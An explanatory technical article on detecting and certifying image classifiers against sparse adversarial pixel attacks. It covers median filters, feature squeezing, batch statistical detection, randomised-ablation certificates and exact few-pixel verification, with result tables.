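A median filter easily removes a pixel that differs sharply from all its neighbours. It replaces each pixel's value with the median, or middle value, of a small window around it, often 3 × 3 pixels. If one pixel in an area of even grey turns white, eight of the nine values in every window that contains it are still grey, so the median is grey and the white dot disappears.

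In a uniform area, an attacker must change at least five of the nine pixels in a window to alter its median. For example, five white pixels in the shape of a plus sign leave a single white pixel after filtering. The attacker therefore needs five times as many pixels to plant one visible dot, and those pixels must be clustered.

A median filter removes slightly less of a single-pixel change in textured areas. Suppose the nine values in a window run from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Raising the 0.3 to 1 moves the middle value only from 0.5 to 0.6, so most of the change is lost. Faint noise can survive much better. If every pixel in an even area moves up or down by 8/255, the middle value of each window is still off by 8/255. A median filter therefore hinders attacks that make a few extreme changes much more than those that make many small ones.

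The filter also damages unaltered images. It erases lines one pixel wide because they fill only three of the nine pixels in a window. In small images such as those in CIFAR-10, fine lines may carry information that the classifier needs.

Feature squeezing, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a method for detecting adversarial images. It runs the classifier on the image it receives and on simplified copies, for example one with a median filter applied and one with fewer colour levels. It flags the image if the classifier's probabilities for these versions differ too much.

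Higher confidence can make an attack easier to detect by comparing the classifier's output before and after filtering the image. Suppose filtering lowers the probability of the wrong class to 5%. For an attack that had reached 98%, that is a drop of 93 percentage points, but for one that had barely flipped the label at 55%, it is only 50. An attacker who knows about the filter can search for changes that fool the classifier both with and without it, so a defense's success against attacks designed without the filter in mind is weak evidence of security.

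### Statistical detection and human notice

Some newer detectors look for signs of attack in a group of images. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, compare a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones:

1. Run both sets through the classifier and take the features from its last hidden layer.
2. Measure how widely the features spread in each set, and how they respond when random noise is added to the images.
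3. Combine the differences between the two sets into one number.
4. Shuffle all the images into two new groups many times and recompute the number. Flag the batch if the real difference is larger than, say, 95% of the shuffled ones.

In this test, the shuffling keeps false alarms to about 5% of clean batches. An alarm shows only that the batch differs from the reference set, which can also happen when the images come from a new camera. It doesn't identify which image was altered.

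USAD detected dense attacks capped at 4/255 almost every time with batches of only ten images. In some tests, as few as 20% of the images in a batch were adversarial. The researchers also report that USAD remained robust to an attacker who adapted to it.

The main results are for dense attacks, so they don't include a detection rate for sparse ones. Croce and Hein found that CornerSearch's changes affected 0.21% of the input values on average but 19.45% of the units in the last hidden layer, which is the layer USAD examines. Their finding doesn't show whether these effects are distinctive enough to detect.

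Software can detect attacks that people often miss, so a high detection rate doesn't show that people would notice anything. In the study of attacks on vision-language models, participants flagged only 27.4% of the images with changes capped at 8/255, while USAD detected much fainter changes in whole batches. The opposite can happen with a white dot in the sky, which a viewer sees at once but takes for dust. A median filter would remove the dot either way.

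### Certificates from deleted pixels

Unlike robust accuracy measured with attacks, a certificate holds against every possible attack within its pixel budget. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, obtain certificates by making a classifier vote on incomplete copies of the image:

1. Choose m pixels at random and delete all the others. A special code marks deleted pixels so that the network can't confuse them with black ones.
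2. Classify the result with a network trained on such incomplete images.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and output the class with the most votes.

If an attacker changes k of the image's d pixels, a vote can change only if at least one of those k pixels is among the m that remain. The probability of this is

Δ = 1 − C(d − k, m) / C(d, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. No class can gain or lose more than this share of the votes. If the correct class has a share above ½ + Δ, it therefore keeps its majority after any change to k pixels. The new colours don't matter, because a deleted pixel has no effect on the vote.

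If 45 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels remain and the attacker changes 8, Δ is 0.38, so the correct class needs about 88% of the votes. With 12 changed pixels, Δ exceeds one half, and even a unanimous vote isn't enough for a certificate.

Keeping more pixels makes each vote more accurate but also more likely to be based on a changed pixel. With 5 pixels kept, the MNIST classifier was right on only 32% of images. With 100, it was right on 98.8%, but the median certified count, which treats misclassified images as having no certificate, was 4. Levine and Feizi got the best certificates with the settings below.

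| Dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy with ablation | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Median certified count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 (5.7%) | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 (7.3%) | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 (2.0%) | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 pixels |

The guarantee lowers clean accuracy on photographs by about 15 points. Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because 10,000 random copies give only an estimate of the true share of votes. Levine and Feizi set the confidence level at 95%.

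### Certified counts and attack counts

A certificate gives a lower bound on the number of pixels an attacker needs, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. The table shows both bounds, with a dash where Levine and Feizi don't report a count.

| Dataset | Certified for the ablation classifier | Attack succeeds on the ablation classifier | Attack succeeds on an undefended classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
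| MNIST | 8 | 31 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | – | 2 |
| ImageNet | 16 | – | At most 5 |

All the figures are medians. Those for undefended classifiers come from the Pointwise attack on MNIST, CornerSearch on CIFAR-10 and σ-zero on ImageNet. The ImageNet median is 5 coordinates, which means at most five pixels. Only the first two counts for MNIST refer to the same classifier.

For that classifier, the true median should lie between 8 and 31. The upper figure comes from running one black-box attack, the Pointwise attack, on 275 images. A stronger attack might lower it, and a tighter proof might raise the lower figure. Levine and Feizi also counted an attack as successful if it made the vote too close to call.

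Their comparison also includes an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The Pointwise attack needed a median of 4 pixels to fool this network, compared with 9 for an ordinary one. This agrees with CornerSearch's result on the ℓ∞-trained network.

### Exact checks of a few pixels

Randomised ablation replaces the original classifier with a less accurate one, whereas exact verifiers analyse the original network. They try to prove, without sampling error, that no change to k pixels alters the network's answer. An MNIST image contains about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels, too many for a verifier to check one at a time.

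*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) describes how to check many sets of pixels together. If the classifier's answer stays the same however the pixels in a large set change, it also stays the same for every smaller set inside it. A covering design is a collection of large sets in which every possible small set lies inside at least one large set. For four pixels numbered 1, 3, 7 and 8, the sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain all six pairs, so three checks replace six. The saving is much larger when each set contains dozens of pixels.

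To check a set, the verifier replaces the network with a linear function that never exceeds the correct class's lead over a rival class. The worst case for a linear function is easy to find by adding up the largest reductions that k pixels can cause, as in the five-coordinate example. If the lead is still positive after these reductions, the set is safe. If not, the approximation may be too crude, so the verifier splits the set and tries again.

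These approximations can be very loose. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) reports that an earlier method of this kind often failed to prove robustness to even one changed pixel.

Deng, He and colleagues (2026) split the problem more flexibly in *FocusBranch*. They choose a set of pixels and require a minimum number of the changes to fall inside it. With a budget of four pixels and a minimum of two, for example, at most two changed pixels can lie outside the set. This rules out some of the most damaging combinations, which tightens the bound. If the bound still fails when only k fixed pixels remain, an exact solver either proves them safe or returns an adversarial example.

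At five pixels, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, taking an average of 75 and 151 seconds respectively. The best earlier verifier completed 42.5% and 61.4%. These percentages measure how often a verifier finishes a proof, not how many images in a dataset are robust. On images as small as those in MNIST, five pixels is not far below the median of 7 to 9 that attacks need to fool undefended networks.

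Large photographs are much harder because a 224 × 224 image contains about 3 × 10²¹ sets of five pixels, a billion times as many as an MNIST image. Deng and colleagues used 13 networks and small images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing in the same format) and CIFAR-10, with only ten from CIFAR-10.

The same approach could in principle also cover limits on magnitude and confidence. A magnitude cap only narrows the range in which each pixel can vary, which makes the bounds tighter. For confidence, the verifier could prove that no attack within the budget raises a wrong class's score κ or more above the correct class's, even if some attacks change the prediction.
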